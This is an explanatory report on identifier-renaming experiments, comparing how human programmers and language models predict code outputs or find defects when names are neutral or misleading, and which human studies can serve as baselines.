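# Testing whether language models reason about code, using experiments on how programmers read names

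## What names do in a program, and why changing them makes a test

Identifier renaming is a way to test how a reader of computer code, human or machine, works out what the code does. The tester changes the names the author gave to the parts of a program, leaves alone everything that affects the program's behaviour, and asks the same question about both versions. Researchers have studied programmers this way since the 1970s. More recently they have used the same method on large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and now write and review a great deal of software. They want to know whether a model's right answers about a program come from the program's instructions or from what the names suggest.

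### Identifiers, scope and consistent renaming

A program is a set of instructions that a computer carries out on some data. Programmers divide it into functions, pieces that take inputs and return a result. Here is a short one in Python, a widely used programming language:

```python
def count_above(values, limit):
    count = 0
    for value in values:
        if value > limit:
            count = count + 1
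    return count
```

The first line names the function, `count_above`, and its two inputs, or parameters: a list of numbers, `values`, and a single number, `limit`. The second line creates a variable, a named quantity that can change, called `count` and sets it to 0. The function then goes through the list one number at a time and adds 1 to `count` whenever the number is greater than `limit`. The last line returns `count`. For the list [3, 8, 5, 9] and the limit 5, the result is 2, because only 8 and 9 are greater than 5.

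The programmer chose five names, or identifiers, here: `count_above`, `values`, `limit`, `count` and `value`. Words such as `for`, `if` and `return` are part of Python, and nobody can rename them. In large open-source projects, identifiers make up about a third of the tokens (the separate words and symbols) and about two thirds of the characters, according to figures that Regev, Soloveitchik and Feitelson (2021) cite in *Using Non-Verbal Expressions as a Tool in Naming Research*.

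To the computer, an identifier is only a label. According to the Python documentation's *Execution model*, "Names refer to objects". Binding connects a name to an object, and happens when, for example, a function receives its parameters. When the interpreter, the program that runs Python code, reaches `limit`, it looks up the object the name refers to, finds 5 and uses that value. The word's English meaning doesn't affect the result, so `floor` or `x7` would have led to the same 5.

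Each binding holds only within a certain region of the program, called its scope. The `count` inside `count_above` belongs to that function, and another function can have its own `count` without the two interfering. When the same name has bindings at several levels, Python uses the innermost, a rule set out in an older edition of the Python documentation. Renaming must therefore change the identifiers that share a binding, not every identifier with the same spelling. Consistent renaming, which logicians call alpha-renaming, replaces an identifier and all references to it so that the program behaves exactly as before. If `limit` is changed to `floor` in the first line but not in the comparison, Python stops with an error. If `value` is changed to `limit`, the comparison becomes `limit > limit`, which is never true, so the function returns 0 for every list. Similarly, when a lawyer replaces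 "the Seller" with "Party A" in a contract, the obligations stay the same if every mention is replaced and nobody else in the contract is already called Party A.

Here are two consistent renamings of the function. The first uses neutral names, placeholders that reveal nothing about purpose:

```python
def func1(var1, var2):
    var3 = 0
    for var4 in var1:
        if var4 > var2:
            var3 = var3 + 1
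    return var3
```

The second uses misleading names, which suggest a purpose the code does not have:

```python
def sum_below(prices, floor):
    total = 0
    for price in prices:
        if price > floor:
            total = total + 1
    return total
```

All three functions return 2 for [3, 8, 5, 9] and 5. The name-implied answer is what a function would return if it did what its names suggest. For `sum_below(prices, floor)`, that means adding up the prices lower than the floor. Only 3 is lower than 5, so the name-implied answer is 3.

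### Two routes to understanding

*NatGen* (2022), a paper on training models to rewrite awkward code the way developers would write it, describes source code as having two channels of information. Interpreters and compilers (programs that translate code for the machine) use the formal channel. People rely on the natural channel of variable names and comments to understand code and to communicate with one another. Renaming a variable changes the natural channel but not the formal one.

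Psychologists of programming have long studied how people put the two together. Wyrich (2023), in *Source Code Comprehension*, traces the most influential account to Ruven Brooks, who published it in 1978 and elaborated it in 1983. In this account, known as top-down comprehension, programmers guess what a program is for as soon as they have any information about it, then look in the code for signs that support or contradict the guess, and refine it until it fits. Brooks called these signs beacons. von Mayrhauser and Vans (1995), in *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution*, give two examples from a sorting program, the procedure name `Sort` and a statement inside a loop that swaps two items.

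A top-down reader of `sum_below` would guess from the name that the function adds up low prices. The reader would then expect the loop to contain a less-than sign and a line that adds `price` to `total`, but it contains a greater-than sign and a line that adds 1. On Brooks's account, a hypothesis can fail because the reader cannot find the code that would verify it, and a careful reader would abandon the guess at this point. A hurried reader might not, because the function does have a loop, a comparison and a variable named `total`. A real summing function would have these too, so the reader could mistake them for confirmation.

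The other route starts from the statements. Ben Shneiderman and Richard Mayer proposed in 1979 that programmers recognise what small groups of statements do and join these chunks into larger ones until they understand the whole program. This is called bottom-up comprehension, and a reader of `func1` has little choice but to use it. The variable `var3` starts at 0. The first number, 3, is not greater than 5, so `var3` stays at 0. The next number, 8, raises it to 1. The number 5 is not greater than 5, so `var3` stays at 1, and 9 raises it to 2. Most programmers will notice as they read that the loop is counting. Adding 1 inside an `if` is such a familiar idiom that it works as a beacon, so a reader has some clues to the program's purpose even when the names are neutral.

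Wyrich reports later work by Jürgen Koenemann and Scott Robertson, who concluded that programmers mainly read code top-down and go bottom-up when they have no hypothesis, when a hypothesis has failed, or when a piece of code bears directly on their task. Crosby, Scholtz and Wiedenbeck (2002), in *The Roles Beacons Play in Comprehension for Novice and Expert Programmers*, found that experienced programmers concentrated on the important areas of a program and seemed to rely on beacons, whereas novices hardly distinguished one area from another. That result is a reason to doubt that good readers of code look past the names.

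### Keeping the behaviour and changing the text

Consistent renaming is one of many semantics-preserving transformations, which are rewrites of code that leave its behaviour unchanged. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) swapped the two sides of operations, replaced one type of loop with another and inserted code that has no effect, and they tested renaming separately. Such rewriting is called obfuscation when it is meant to make code hard to read. Software companies use it to protect their products from copying and tampering. Some obfuscation methods are far more drastic than renaming. Control-flow flattening, for instance, breaks a program into blocks and adds a dispatcher that decides which block runs next, so the order on the page no longer shows the order of execution.

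Renaming has an advantage over flattening as a test of reasoning. It leaves the number and order of the steps unchanged, so tracing `func1` takes exactly as many steps as tracing `count_above`. A reader of a flattened version has to keep track of the dispatcher as well as the count, and a lower score might reflect only the extra bookkeeping. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) gives some evidence that it does. It tested seven small open models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that accuracy on flattened Python programs tended to be lower where the dispatcher had more states.

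The most common task that testers set, and the one used in this example, is output prediction, in which the reader states exactly what a function returns for a given input without running it. Grading takes no judgement, since the tester can run the program and compare. The correct answer also stays the same under every consistent renaming, which is not obviously true of a question such as "what is this function for?" But Wyrich separates what code does from what it should do and from what its author intended, and output prediction tests only the first. A reader could arrive at 2 by following the four numbers through `func1` without noticing that it counts anything.

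### What each way of reading predicts

A correct answer to the original `count_above` shows little about how the reader got it. A reader could get 2 by tracing the code, by trusting the name and counting the numbers above 5, or by remembering the result from seeing the same function and input before. A model could well have memorized the result, since its training text may include the test. Changing the names and the input distinguishes these methods. In the table, the list is always [3, 8, 5, 9].

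| How the reader answers | `count_above`, limit 5 | `func1`, limit 5 | `sum_below`, limit 5 | `count_above`, limit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces the code | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Follows the names | 2 | has nothing to follow | 3 | 4 |
| Recalls a stored answer | 2 | probably fails | probably fails | 2 |

Real readers will fall between the rows. Someone who mostly traces may still let a name settle a doubtful step, so misleading names should shift answers toward 3 over many trials and programs. A single 3 proves little, because a reader who mistakes "greater than" for "greater than or equal to" will also count the 5 and answer 3. That mistake should be about as common under neutral names, so the tester needs to measure how much more often readers answer 3 under `sum_below` than under `func1`.

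Other wrong answers are informative too. A reader who trusts the word "sum" but reads the comparison correctly will add 8 and 9 and answer 17. One who trusts "below" but sees that the loop counts will answer 1. Both were partly misled by the names, and a tester who looks only for 3 will miss them. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* that a fall in score does not show how names affected the reading, so they also check whether a model's outputs move toward the meaning of the misleading names.

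Testing for recall requires the change in the last column of the table. If the limit changes from 5 to 2, all four numbers qualify and the answer becomes 4, but a reader working from memory will still say 2. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test by giving models new inputs for programs from public benchmarks and counting how often they returned the old input's output. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, from April 2025, did so on nine competition programs with their original names, on five when visually confusing strings replaced the names, and on three with misleading names. The counts are small, but they fit the idea that familiar names can help a model recall a stored answer.

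A reader can do worse on renamed code without having memorised the original. *ALIAS* (2026), a study of models that write specifications in the formal language TLA+, found that renaming lowered the correctness of Claude Opus 4.8 by about a third, which would count as memorisation under one existing type of test. But in the study's training experiments, renaming also lowered scores by 4.9 percentage points on tasks the models had not seen, where they had no memorised answers to rely on. The size of the effect may differ when models predict outputs instead of writing specifications, but a fall after renaming would still not be enough to show memorisation.

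### Why the test needs people as well

Le, Pham and colleagues argue that if a model truly understands a program, its behaviour should remain stable when the names change and the semantics do not. Many programmers would fail this strict standard, since misleading beacons can give people a false first reading too, but we don't conclude that they cannot reason about code. Shen and colleagues conclude more mildly that "neither humans nor models should be expected to ignore names", and ask how a reader revises a conclusion when a name conflicts with other evidence.

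Readers of code have good reasons to use names. If `count_above` called a second function, `is_valid`, whose code was somewhere else, the name would be the best evidence available of what `is_valid` does. And a programmer who came across `sum_below` at work might reasonably suspect that the name was right and the body had a bug. Most of these reasons don't apply to output prediction, where the task is to say what the code in front of the reader returns. But readers still bring a habit of trusting names, because names in ordinary code are nearly always right.

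A model's sensitivity to names does not by itself show that it isn't reasoning. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 80% when misleading names replace the originals. If programmers' accuracy falls just as far on the same programs, the drop is weak evidence of a flaw specific to the model. If their accuracy barely falls, the model has a weakness that programmers lack. Researchers still disagree about how large a drop, or what kind, should count as a failure, but any standard that compares models with programmers requires measuring programmers too.

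Interpreting a model's starting score requires a human comparison as much as interpreting its drop does. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen compared their models with 50 computer science undergraduates from an earlier study, who had predicted the outputs of 20 short Python and JavaScript functions. With the original names, the students were right only about 40% of the time. A model that scored 60% would have done better than the students, but a reader who assumed that people find such functions easy would think it had done poorly.

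*40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) covers 95 studies from 1979 to 2019 in which people had to understand particular lines of code. In the study it describes at length, Johannes Hofmeister and colleagues had professional developers look for defects in short C# programs whose identifiers were whole words, abbreviations or single letters. The developers were quickest with whole words.

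## What experiments on programmers found

### How much time good names save

In *Influence of Identifier Length and Semantics on the Comprehensibility of Source Code*, Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt (2016) measured the size of that advantage. They tested 72 developers, who had been programming for 14 years on average. Each received three 15-line functions, one with words as identifiers (such as `customer`), one with abbreviations (`cus`) and one with single letters (`a`). Every function contained a semantic defect, a mistake that leaves the code valid but makes it do the wrong thing. One function should have collected the curly brackets in a text but added each one to the wrong list.

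Developers took a median of 1 minute 25 seconds to find the defect when names were whole words, 1 minute 39 seconds when they were abbreviations and 1 minute 40 seconds when they were single letters. A few very slow searches can distort an average time, so Hofmeister and colleagues converted the times into speeds. Developers found 0.78 defects a minute with whole words and about 0.65 with abbreviations or single letters, so they were about 20% faster with whole words. Abbreviations are longer than single letters, but developers didn't find defects any faster with them, so length alone doesn't explain the result. The developers seem to have gained from the meaning of the words.

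The average gain was 20%, but it varied a lot between developers. The effect size in this experiment, 0.32, is the average difference between a developer's speed with whole words and with short names, divided by the standard deviation of that difference across developers. If the differences follow a bell curve, a value of 0.32 means that about 63% of developers would be faster with whole words and 37% with short names. Some of the variation probably comes from the code, since each developer saw a different function in each naming style and some defects are harder to spot than others.

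More descriptive names can also improve on single words. In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension* (Schankin, Berger and colleagues, 2018), 88 Java developers aged 19 to 32 looked for defects in 27-line programs. For example, a parameter in a program that converts text from one naming format to another was called either `input` or the more descriptive `notConverted`. Participants found semantic defects about 30 seconds (14%) sooner with the longer names. The effect was small (0.27) and only just statistically significant, since chance would produce a gap this large about 5% of the time if names made no difference.

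The participants could see only seven lines at once, so the experimenters could follow their reading by tracking how they scrolled. When the code had descriptive names, participants changed scrolling direction 24% less often and spent more of their time on the lines before the defect. They may have gone back less because they remembered better what those lines did.

Names made no measurable difference when the same people looked for syntax errors, such as a missing bracket or semicolon. Schankin and colleagues point out that Hofmeister's developers, too, benefited from whole words only when the task required them to understand the code in depth. This makes sense, because a reader can spot a missing bracket without knowing what the program is for. The semantic defect in the conversion program was a call to a function that lowercases a word's first letter instead of the one that capitalises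 it. Both calls are valid Java, so only someone who knows what the program should produce can tell that the first is wrong.

These results describe the speed of people who succeeded. Schankin and colleagues left out participants who needed more than three attempts or more than ten minutes to find a defect, and among the rest the number of failed attempts didn't depend on the names. The results therefore provide no human baseline for how far a model's accuracy should fall.

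### Explaining what a function does

In an earlier experiment with a different task, names did affect how well people performed, and not only how fast. Lawrie, Morrell and colleagues (2007), in *Effective Identifier Names for Comprehension and Memory*, showed 128 students and professionals up to twelve functions in C, C++ or Java. Half the functions were textbook algorithms and half came from production code. The experimenters removed the comments and replaced every function's name with `fXX`, so readers could rely only on the structure and the other identifiers. Participants studied each function for a minute or two and then described its purpose from memory. Two raters marked the descriptions from 0 to 5, where 3 meant half right and 4 meant mostly correct.

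The average mark was 3.91 with full words, 3.72 with abbreviations and 3.10 with single letters. The difference between full words and abbreviations was small enough to be due to chance, but marks were clearly lower with single letters than with either of the others.

The averages hide large differences between functions. Full words beat single letters by a statistically significant margin on only three of the twelve. One of these was the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a method of finding prime numbers. The average mark was 4.98 for the version with the full-word name `isPrimeNumber`, which nearly states what the function does, and 4.48 for the version with `isPriNum`. Fewer readers recognised the function from `pn`. Names hardly mattered for quicksort, a sorting method so familiar that most readers could identify it from its structure.

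The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of names on the other nine functions. The 1,087 descriptions covered 36 versions, or about 30 for each, and Lawrie and colleagues set a strict standard for significance because they were making so many comparisons. The experiment does show that the effect of poor names depends heavily on the function, so a test with only a few functions could find an effect or find none, depending on which functions it used.

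Lawrie's abbreviations were nearly as good as full words, whereas Hofmeister's were no better than single letters. The most likely reason is that Lawrie's were easier to decipher. Most programmers can recover "is prime number" from `isPriNum`, but `cus` could stand for several things. Lawrie's single letters were also the initials of the full words, so `pn` hinted at "prime number", while Hofmeister's simply followed the alphabet. An older experiment by Takang and colleagues, which Lawrie and colleagues review, shortened `CalculateNumericScore` to `CaNuSc`. First-year students rated programs with full words as easier to understand than programs with these abbreviations, but fuller names did not measurably improve their test scores, though comments did.

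Several other experiments found no effect. *Fixing Faults in C and Java Source Code* (Scanniello, Risi and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments, with 100 participants in total, in which using abbreviations or full words as names made no difference to the effort, effectiveness or efficiency of fixing faults. *Abbreviated vs. Full-Word Identifier Names* (2021), from the software research digest It Will Never Work in Theory, includes work in which changing variable names made no significant difference to people's ability to modify code. A survey in the same work found that programmers strongly associate certain letters with certain types and meanings, so even a single-letter name can convey information. In an experiment with 43 participants, Al Madi found no significant effect of names that resemble one another.

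The effect of names also seems to depend on what the reader needs to know about the code. In a 1994 experiment, Teasley gave novice programmers code with either meaningful or nonsense variable names and asked about the individual operations, the order in which they run, the program's state at a given point, and its overall function. According to the *Extended Online Appendix*, a table of findings from research on program comprehension, nonsense names harmed the novices' knowledge of the program's function but not their lower-level knowledge. Predicting an output depends mostly on lower-level knowledge, so this result suggests that removing good names should harm output prediction less than descriptions of the program's purpose.

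### When the original names are poor

Removing names can only do harm if the names were helping. Gellenbeck and Cook found around 1991 that meaningful procedure and variable names both serve as beacons. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson (2017) studied how much the variable names in real code contribute. They chose six methods (Java's term for functions that belong to a class) from popular open-source libraries and asked nine professional developers from one company in Israel to explain aloud what each method did without seeing the method's name.

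For some methods, a developer saw the original variable names from the start. For others, the developer first saw only `a`, `b`, `c` and so on, then received the real names in two steps, one for the parameters and one for the local variables (those a method creates for its own use), in random order. The developers therefore had some help from the original names, so the times in the right-hand column probably understate how long they would have needed without it.

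| Method | Original names from the start | Letters first |
|---|---|---|
| `reverse` | 2.5–8 minutes | 7–19 minutes |
| `indexOfAny` | 2–7 minutes | 12.5–22 minutes |
| `substringsBetween` | 6–15 minutes | 15–18 minutes |
| `repeat` | 3.5–6.5 minutes | 5–11 minutes |
| `replaceChars` | 4.5–10 minutes, two of four wrong | 8–12 minutes, all correct |
| `abbreviateMiddle` | one wrong, one gave up after 21 minutes | similar times, all correct |

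Good names helped a lot with the first three methods, and the differences were statistically significant despite the tiny groups. Good names also drew attention to details of the code. The `reverse` method reverses part of an array, stopping one place before the index that marks the end of the range. Every developer who started with letters as names overlooked this until the parameter name `endIndexExclusive` appeared, even though the code visibly subtracts 1. Anyone predicting the method's output would have got it wrong for the same reason. Neutral names can make a reader miss something even when the code contains everything needed for the right answer.

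The original names gave no clear benefit in the other three methods. In `repeat`, the names `size` and `len` meant almost the same thing, and `count` did not count anything. The names caused more trouble in `replaceChars`, which replaces characters one by one, so searching for "ab" and replacing with "xy" turns every a into x and every b into y. Two of the four developers who saw the names `searchChars` and `replaceChars` insisted that the method replaced one whole string with another. Everyone who first saw letters in place of the names got it right. In `abbreviateMiddle`, a variable whose name was a misspelling of `targetString` held a whole number.

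Avidan and Feitelson had not chosen these methods for their bad names, and hadn't noticed how bad the names were. Six methods are too few to estimate how common such names are, especially since the researchers left out methods whose purpose was too easy to guess. But the result is a problem for any test that assumes the original names are helpful. If a model scores the same on original and neutral names, it may be ignoring names, or the original names may not have been useful. Having a group of people read both versions can help show which explanation is right.

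The original name is also only one of many that a programmer might have chosen. In *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments*, Alpern, Lazer and colleagues (2024) repeated earlier work on how developers choose names, and estimated a median chance of 6% that two developers would give a variable the same name. Their experiments confirmed the earlier results but didn't test how well anyone understood the code.

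### Predicting outputs from renamed code

None of the experiments described so far asked programmers for the exact result of a function. Siegmund and colleagues did use output prediction, in studies that scanned programmers' brains. *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2017 follow-up in which code with meaningful cues required significantly less activation, across all the relevant brain areas, than code that people had to work through from the bottom up. Lower activation suggests that the cues saved effort, but it doesn't show that people made fewer mistakes.

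Nguyen and colleagues measured the mistakes in the study of 50 computer science undergraduates mentioned earlier. It is the closest human counterpart to the tests that researchers give language models. They took ten Python and ten JavaScript functions from HumanEval-X, a public collection of short programming problems. Each function had fewer than 15 lines and a moderate number of branches. The students sat in one room for up to 75 minutes with pencil and paper, and each answered 12 questions, for a total of 600 answers. They could not run the code or look anything up.

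Each function came in five versions: with its original variable names, with neutral names, with misleading names, with altered control flow, and with altered control flow and neutral names. The input stayed the same in all five, and no student saw the same function twice. The misleading names came from other real programs. In one function, `n` became `_lastNSecs`.

| Version | All answers correct | JavaScript | Python |
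|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 40.5% | 43.3% | 37.5% |
| Neutral names | 38.7% | 21.3% | 52.5% |
| Misleading names | 38.0% | 26.2% | 50.0% |
| Altered control flow | 34.2% | 25.8% | 42.6% |
| Altered control flow and neutral names | 31.1% | 15.9% | 48.2% |

Overall, renaming seems to have done little harm. Accuracy fell by 1.8 percentage points with neutral names and 2.4 points with misleading ones, compared with 6.3 points with altered control flow and 9.4 points with both changes. This would fit Teasley's finding that nonsense names leave lower-level knowledge intact.

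The results by language are much harder to explain. Neutral names lowered accuracy in JavaScript from 43% to 21% but raised it in Python from 38% to 53%. The small overall drop averages this large fall and large rise, so it describes neither language. Which kind of renaming lowered accuracy more also depends on the mix of questions. Students found Python easier overall, and Python happened to supply more of the answers with neutral names. When the two languages are given equal weight, accuracy is 36.9% with neutral names and 38.1% with misleading ones, so neutral names become more harmful than misleading ones.

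Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original Python names encouraged students to jump to conclusions, and that removing the names made them read more closely. Their example is a function that splits a sentence into a list of words. Students who saw the original names tended to report the right words but forgot to write them as a list, and accuracy improved when `letter` became `var_bc5a`. Their explanation is plausible for that function, but the difference between the languages could have other causes. The ten Python functions were not necessarily the same problems as the ten JavaScript ones, and a different program did the renaming in each language. Each figure in the last two columns is also based on only 47 to 67 answers, so chance may account for part of the gap.

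Another problem is that the misleading version differs from the original in both its variable names and its function name. Nguyen and colleagues gave the function a misleading name in that version, but replaced its name with a placeholder, `myFunct`, in all the others. If they had used the example from the start of this report, the students would have seen `myFunct(values, limit)` as the original and `sum_below(prices, floor)` as the misleading version. A cleaner comparison would set `sum_below(prices, floor)` against `count_above(values, limit)`, or `myFunct(prices, floor)` against `myFunct(values, limit)`.

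This could bias the result in either direction. A false function name could mislead students more than false variable names would, since it describes the whole function, or it could make them more suspicious. One function, which computes a sequence where each number is the sum of the previous three, was given the misleading name `smoothArea`. That name has so little to do with the code that some students may have stopped trusting the names altogether. The comparison between original and neutral names avoids this problem because both versions hide the function's name. But it measures only how much variable and parameter names help, and leaves out the function name, which readers of ordinary code usually see first.

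The names had a clearer effect on how long students took. They averaged 140 seconds with the original names and about a minute longer with every other version. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed most of this effect. With misleading names, correct answers took longer than incorrect ones in both languages, whereas in most of the other versions correct answers were quicker.

Nguyen and colleagues see this as a sign that misleading names prompt a fast, intuitive answer, which a student must then overrule by tracing the code. The pattern was consistent only under misleading names, which is some evidence that people can overcome such names by taking more time. Because nobody told the students how long to take, careful students may simply have been both slower and more accurate, but then the pattern should have been consistent in every version. Students who took a very long time usually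 answered incorrectly, though, probably because they were stuck.

Scores were low even with the original names, for several reasons. Fourteen of the 50 students had no experience with Python and 16 had none with JavaScript, but everyone had questions in both languages. Some functions also required a lot of arithmetic. For the sequence just mentioned, students had to work out the value for an input of 14, which is 927. Only one of the twelve who saw it with original or misleading names succeeded, and most of the others gave a small number or one close to 14. In the versions with altered control flow, some numbers appeared in hexadecimal, a notation that programmers use for binary data, and students often answered with strings such as "0x0". Unfamiliar notation may therefore explain part of the harm from altered control flow.

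In earlier experiments, which Nguyen and colleagues review, Ceccato and colleagues found that simple techniques such as renaming can hinder people more than complex ones such as opaque predicates, which are conditions that look as if they could be true or false but always have the same result. In Nguyen and colleagues' own JavaScript results, students also did worse with neutral names than with altered control flow, but the Python results showed the opposite. These findings give no good basis for the general claim that renaming is a mild form of obfuscation for people.

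### How experience changes the effect

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether experience makes programmers more or less dependent on names. Teasley found that nonsense names harmed novices and had no effect on experienced programmers. Lawrie and colleagues asked participants how comfortable they were with C, C++ and Java, and found that single-letter names did more harm to those who were less confident in these languages. Years of work and schooling did not predict how well people described a function, but did predict how sure they were of their descriptions. *The impact of identifier style on effort and comprehension* (Binkley, Davis and colleagues, 2012) compared formats such as `countAbove` and `count_above`, and found that the format mattered less to experienced developers than to beginners.

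Schankin and colleagues found the opposite when they grouped participants by years of programming. Those with at least seven years took an average of 208 seconds to find a semantic defect with short names and 160 seconds with descriptive ones. Those with up to six years took 238 and 226 seconds, a difference that could easily be chance. The experimenters tested each group separately and caution that this doesn't establish a difference between the groups. But other work also suggests that experienced readers make more use of such clues. Crosby and colleagues found that experienced readers concentrate on beacons while novices hardly do. Wiedenbeck's 1991 experiments, summarised in the *Extended Online Appendix*, had a similar result and also showed that false beacons tend to mislead programmers about what a program does.

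The two sets of findings may be compatible, because the experiments changed the names in different ways. When names are meaningless, experienced readers can often recognise the code's structure instead, as most of Lawrie's participants did with quicksort, while beginners are less able to do so. When a good name is replaced by a more detailed one, readers need some knowledge of the subject to use the extra detail, and experienced programmers are more likely to have it. Misleading names could then affect experienced readers either more or less than beginners, since experienced readers rely more on clues but are also better able to check them.

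On Nguyen's Python questions, experience helped most when names were misleading. Across all the Python questions, students with no Python experience answered 32% correctly, those with up to a year answered 51%, and those with more answered 52%. In JavaScript, the corresponding rise was only from 25% to 30% and was not statistically significant. But "experienced" means very different things in these studies. Many of the people Schankin and colleagues counted as novices had been programming for five years and would have been in Nguyen's most experienced group. Anyone comparing a model with programmers therefore needs to specify how experienced the programmers were.

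### Which results can serve as a baseline

These experiments don't give testers a single number for how much people depend on names, against which to judge whether a model depends on them too much. This is partly because the experiments measured different things. A 20% change in speed, a fall of 0.8 on a five-point scale and a loss of 2 percentage points in accuracy have no common unit. *Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility* (Oliveira, Bruno and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 54 experiments on ways of writing code and found that 45 measured correctness, which could mean predicting an output, answering questions about a program's behaviour or recalling parts of its text. These tasks call for different skills, and 37% of the experiments tested only one skill.

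A tester can still use an individual result if the model's task and code are similar to those in the experiment. Most of the usable figures measure how long programmers took on short pieces of code.

| Source | What it can supply | What it cannot supply |
|---|---|---|
| Hofmeister and colleagues | The gain in speed from whole words when professionals look for a defect in 15 lines | Any figure for accuracy, or for misleading names |
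| Schankin and colleagues | The time saved by replacing adequate names with descriptive ones | The cost of having no useful names |
| Lawrie and colleagues | The loss in quality when people describe a function with single-letter names | The effect on predicting exact outputs |
| Scanniello and colleagues | A comparison of abbreviations and full words in fixing faults | Any figure for neutral or misleading names |
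| Avidan and Feitelson | Times for explaining real library code, and cases where the original names misled people | Precise averages, with only nine developers |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Students' accuracy and time in output prediction under neutral and misleading variable names | The effect of misleading names alone, or a result that holds in both languages |
| All of these together | A range of effects that depend on the task, the code and the reader | A single human figure for the cost of bad names |

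## Choosing a task in which names should or should not matter

The choice of task determines whether a reader should use the names at all, as well as which human results can serve as a baseline. For example, the function `sum_below` counts the prices above a floor, although its name suggests a sum of the prices below it. If the task is to predict what the function returns for [3, 8, 5, 9] and 5, the answer is 2 whatever the function is called. If the task is to decide whether the function has a bug, the answer depends on the name. The code is wrong in two places if it is meant to add up low prices, but it is correct if the function is called `count_above`.

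A tester therefore needs to know whether the supplied code alone determines the answer. If it does, a reader whose score falls after renaming still had all the information it needed. If it doesn't, renaming may have removed evidence that any sensible person would have used.

### Tasks that the code settles

Output prediction meets this condition as long as the function doesn't call code that the reader can't see. Names don't change the correct answer, so if accuracy drops when the names change, they affected how the reader reached its answer. The drop can be large even in fairly recent models. Spiess and colleagues replaced the identifiers in short Python programs with common names drawn at random from other projects. Accuracy fell from 99% to about 76% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025), but by less than one percentage point for Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025). GPT-5.2's accuracy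 fell about as far when the researchers kept the names and rewrote the code in other ways, so its drop wasn't specific to names.

Feitelson (2021), in *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension*, sorts tasks by the level of understanding they require. Output prediction ranks below summarising because a reader can do it one instruction at a time, so a right answer may not show that the reader understood the code as a whole. In Feitelson's scheme, it becomes a test of comprehension if participants read the code first and then answer without seeing it again. A tester could imitate this with a model by having it describe the function, then giving a fresh copy of the model only the description and an input and asking it for the output.

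Models can also get the output right but the steps wrong, as *CoRE* (2026) found with eight frontier models. For `func1`, a tester could ask for the value of `var3` after each number in the list (0, 1, 1 and 2) as well as the final result.

Type inference is the task of working out what kind of value a variable holds, such as a whole number, a piece of text or a list. After `total = 0`, `total` holds a whole number whatever its name. After `total = load(path)`, where the code of `load` is in another file, the names are the best evidence available. Type inference is useful as a control because a tester can choose variables whose type is clear from the code, or variables whose type must be guessed from names, and keep the rest of the task the same.

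### Why defect finding is rarely settled

In most research on finding security flaws with machine learning, the task is to decide whether a single function contains one. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, found that 88% of 81 papers defined the task this way, and that for more than 90% of the functions in the most popular datasets, nobody could decide the answer from the function alone. One of their examples divides by a parameter called `num_splits` and crashes if it is zero. Whether it can be zero depends on the code that calls the function. If the parameter were named `nonzero_splits`, a reader would have some reason to think that the callers check it, and renaming it would remove that reason.

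Risse and colleagues also trained a simple classifier using only the number of times each word occurred in a function, and it scored about as well as state-of-the-art detectors. If a model's score drops after renaming on such a dataset, the model may therefore have been using words that happen to correlate with the label "vulnerable". The drop can't show that the model failed to work out the answer from the code, because the code usually doesn't contain the answer.

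Scores on yes-or-no questions also depend on how readily a model reports a flaw. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) reviews tests that pair a flawed function with its repaired version. On one of them, every model scored between 49% and 54%, and earlier work had traced such low scores to models giving the same answer for both functions. If renaming made a model report flaws more readily, it would catch more real flaws and raise more false alarms, even if it understood the code no better or worse. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) has a model explain the conditions under which each flaw would occur instead of giving a single yes or no, which is closer to a question that can be answered from the code.

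For ordinary bugs, the tester needs to say what the function should do without relying on its name, such as with a written description or a failing test. The tester also needs a fair baseline. *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability* (2025) took faults that a model had already located and asked it to find them again after adding misleading variable names, misleading comments or code that never runs. Because the test includes only faults the model found the first time, the score can't rise, and it will fall a little by chance if the model's answers vary from run to run. Repeating the question with the original code would show how much of the fall is chance.

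### Four naming conditions across several tasks

The widest comparison of tasks comes from Shen and colleagues, whose September 2026 study introduced a renaming framework called Face/Off. Most of its tasks used 600 samples from CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions with written descriptions. Each function appeared under four naming conditions:

| Condition | Source of the names | What `count_above(values, limit)` might become |
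|---|---|---|
| Original | The programmer | `count_above(values, limit)` |
| Perturbative | Words of similar meaning, sampled with a small language model | `tally_over(numbers, threshold)` |
| Anonymous (neutral names) | Numbered placeholders | `func0(var0, var1)` |
| Confusing (misleading names) | Another function, the donor, chosen at random | `sum_below(prices, floor)` |

The researchers renamed only identifiers that the sample itself defined, and left alone the names of functions from elsewhere.

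In code search, a model ranks functions by how well they fit a request in ordinary language. Names should matter a great deal here, since they may be the only words the code shares with the request. Searches are scored by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the right function's position in the results, so second place earns 1/2. OpenAI's text-embedding-3, from January 2024, scored 0.91 with original names, 0.72 with neutral ones and 0.47 with misleading ones. *CLARC* (2026) also found sharp drops in every model it tested on C and C++ code. These results are good reason to expect search tools to miss badly named code, but they are weak evidence about reasoning, because such a model turns each function into a list of numbers separately from the request, so it cannot check a promising name against the code.

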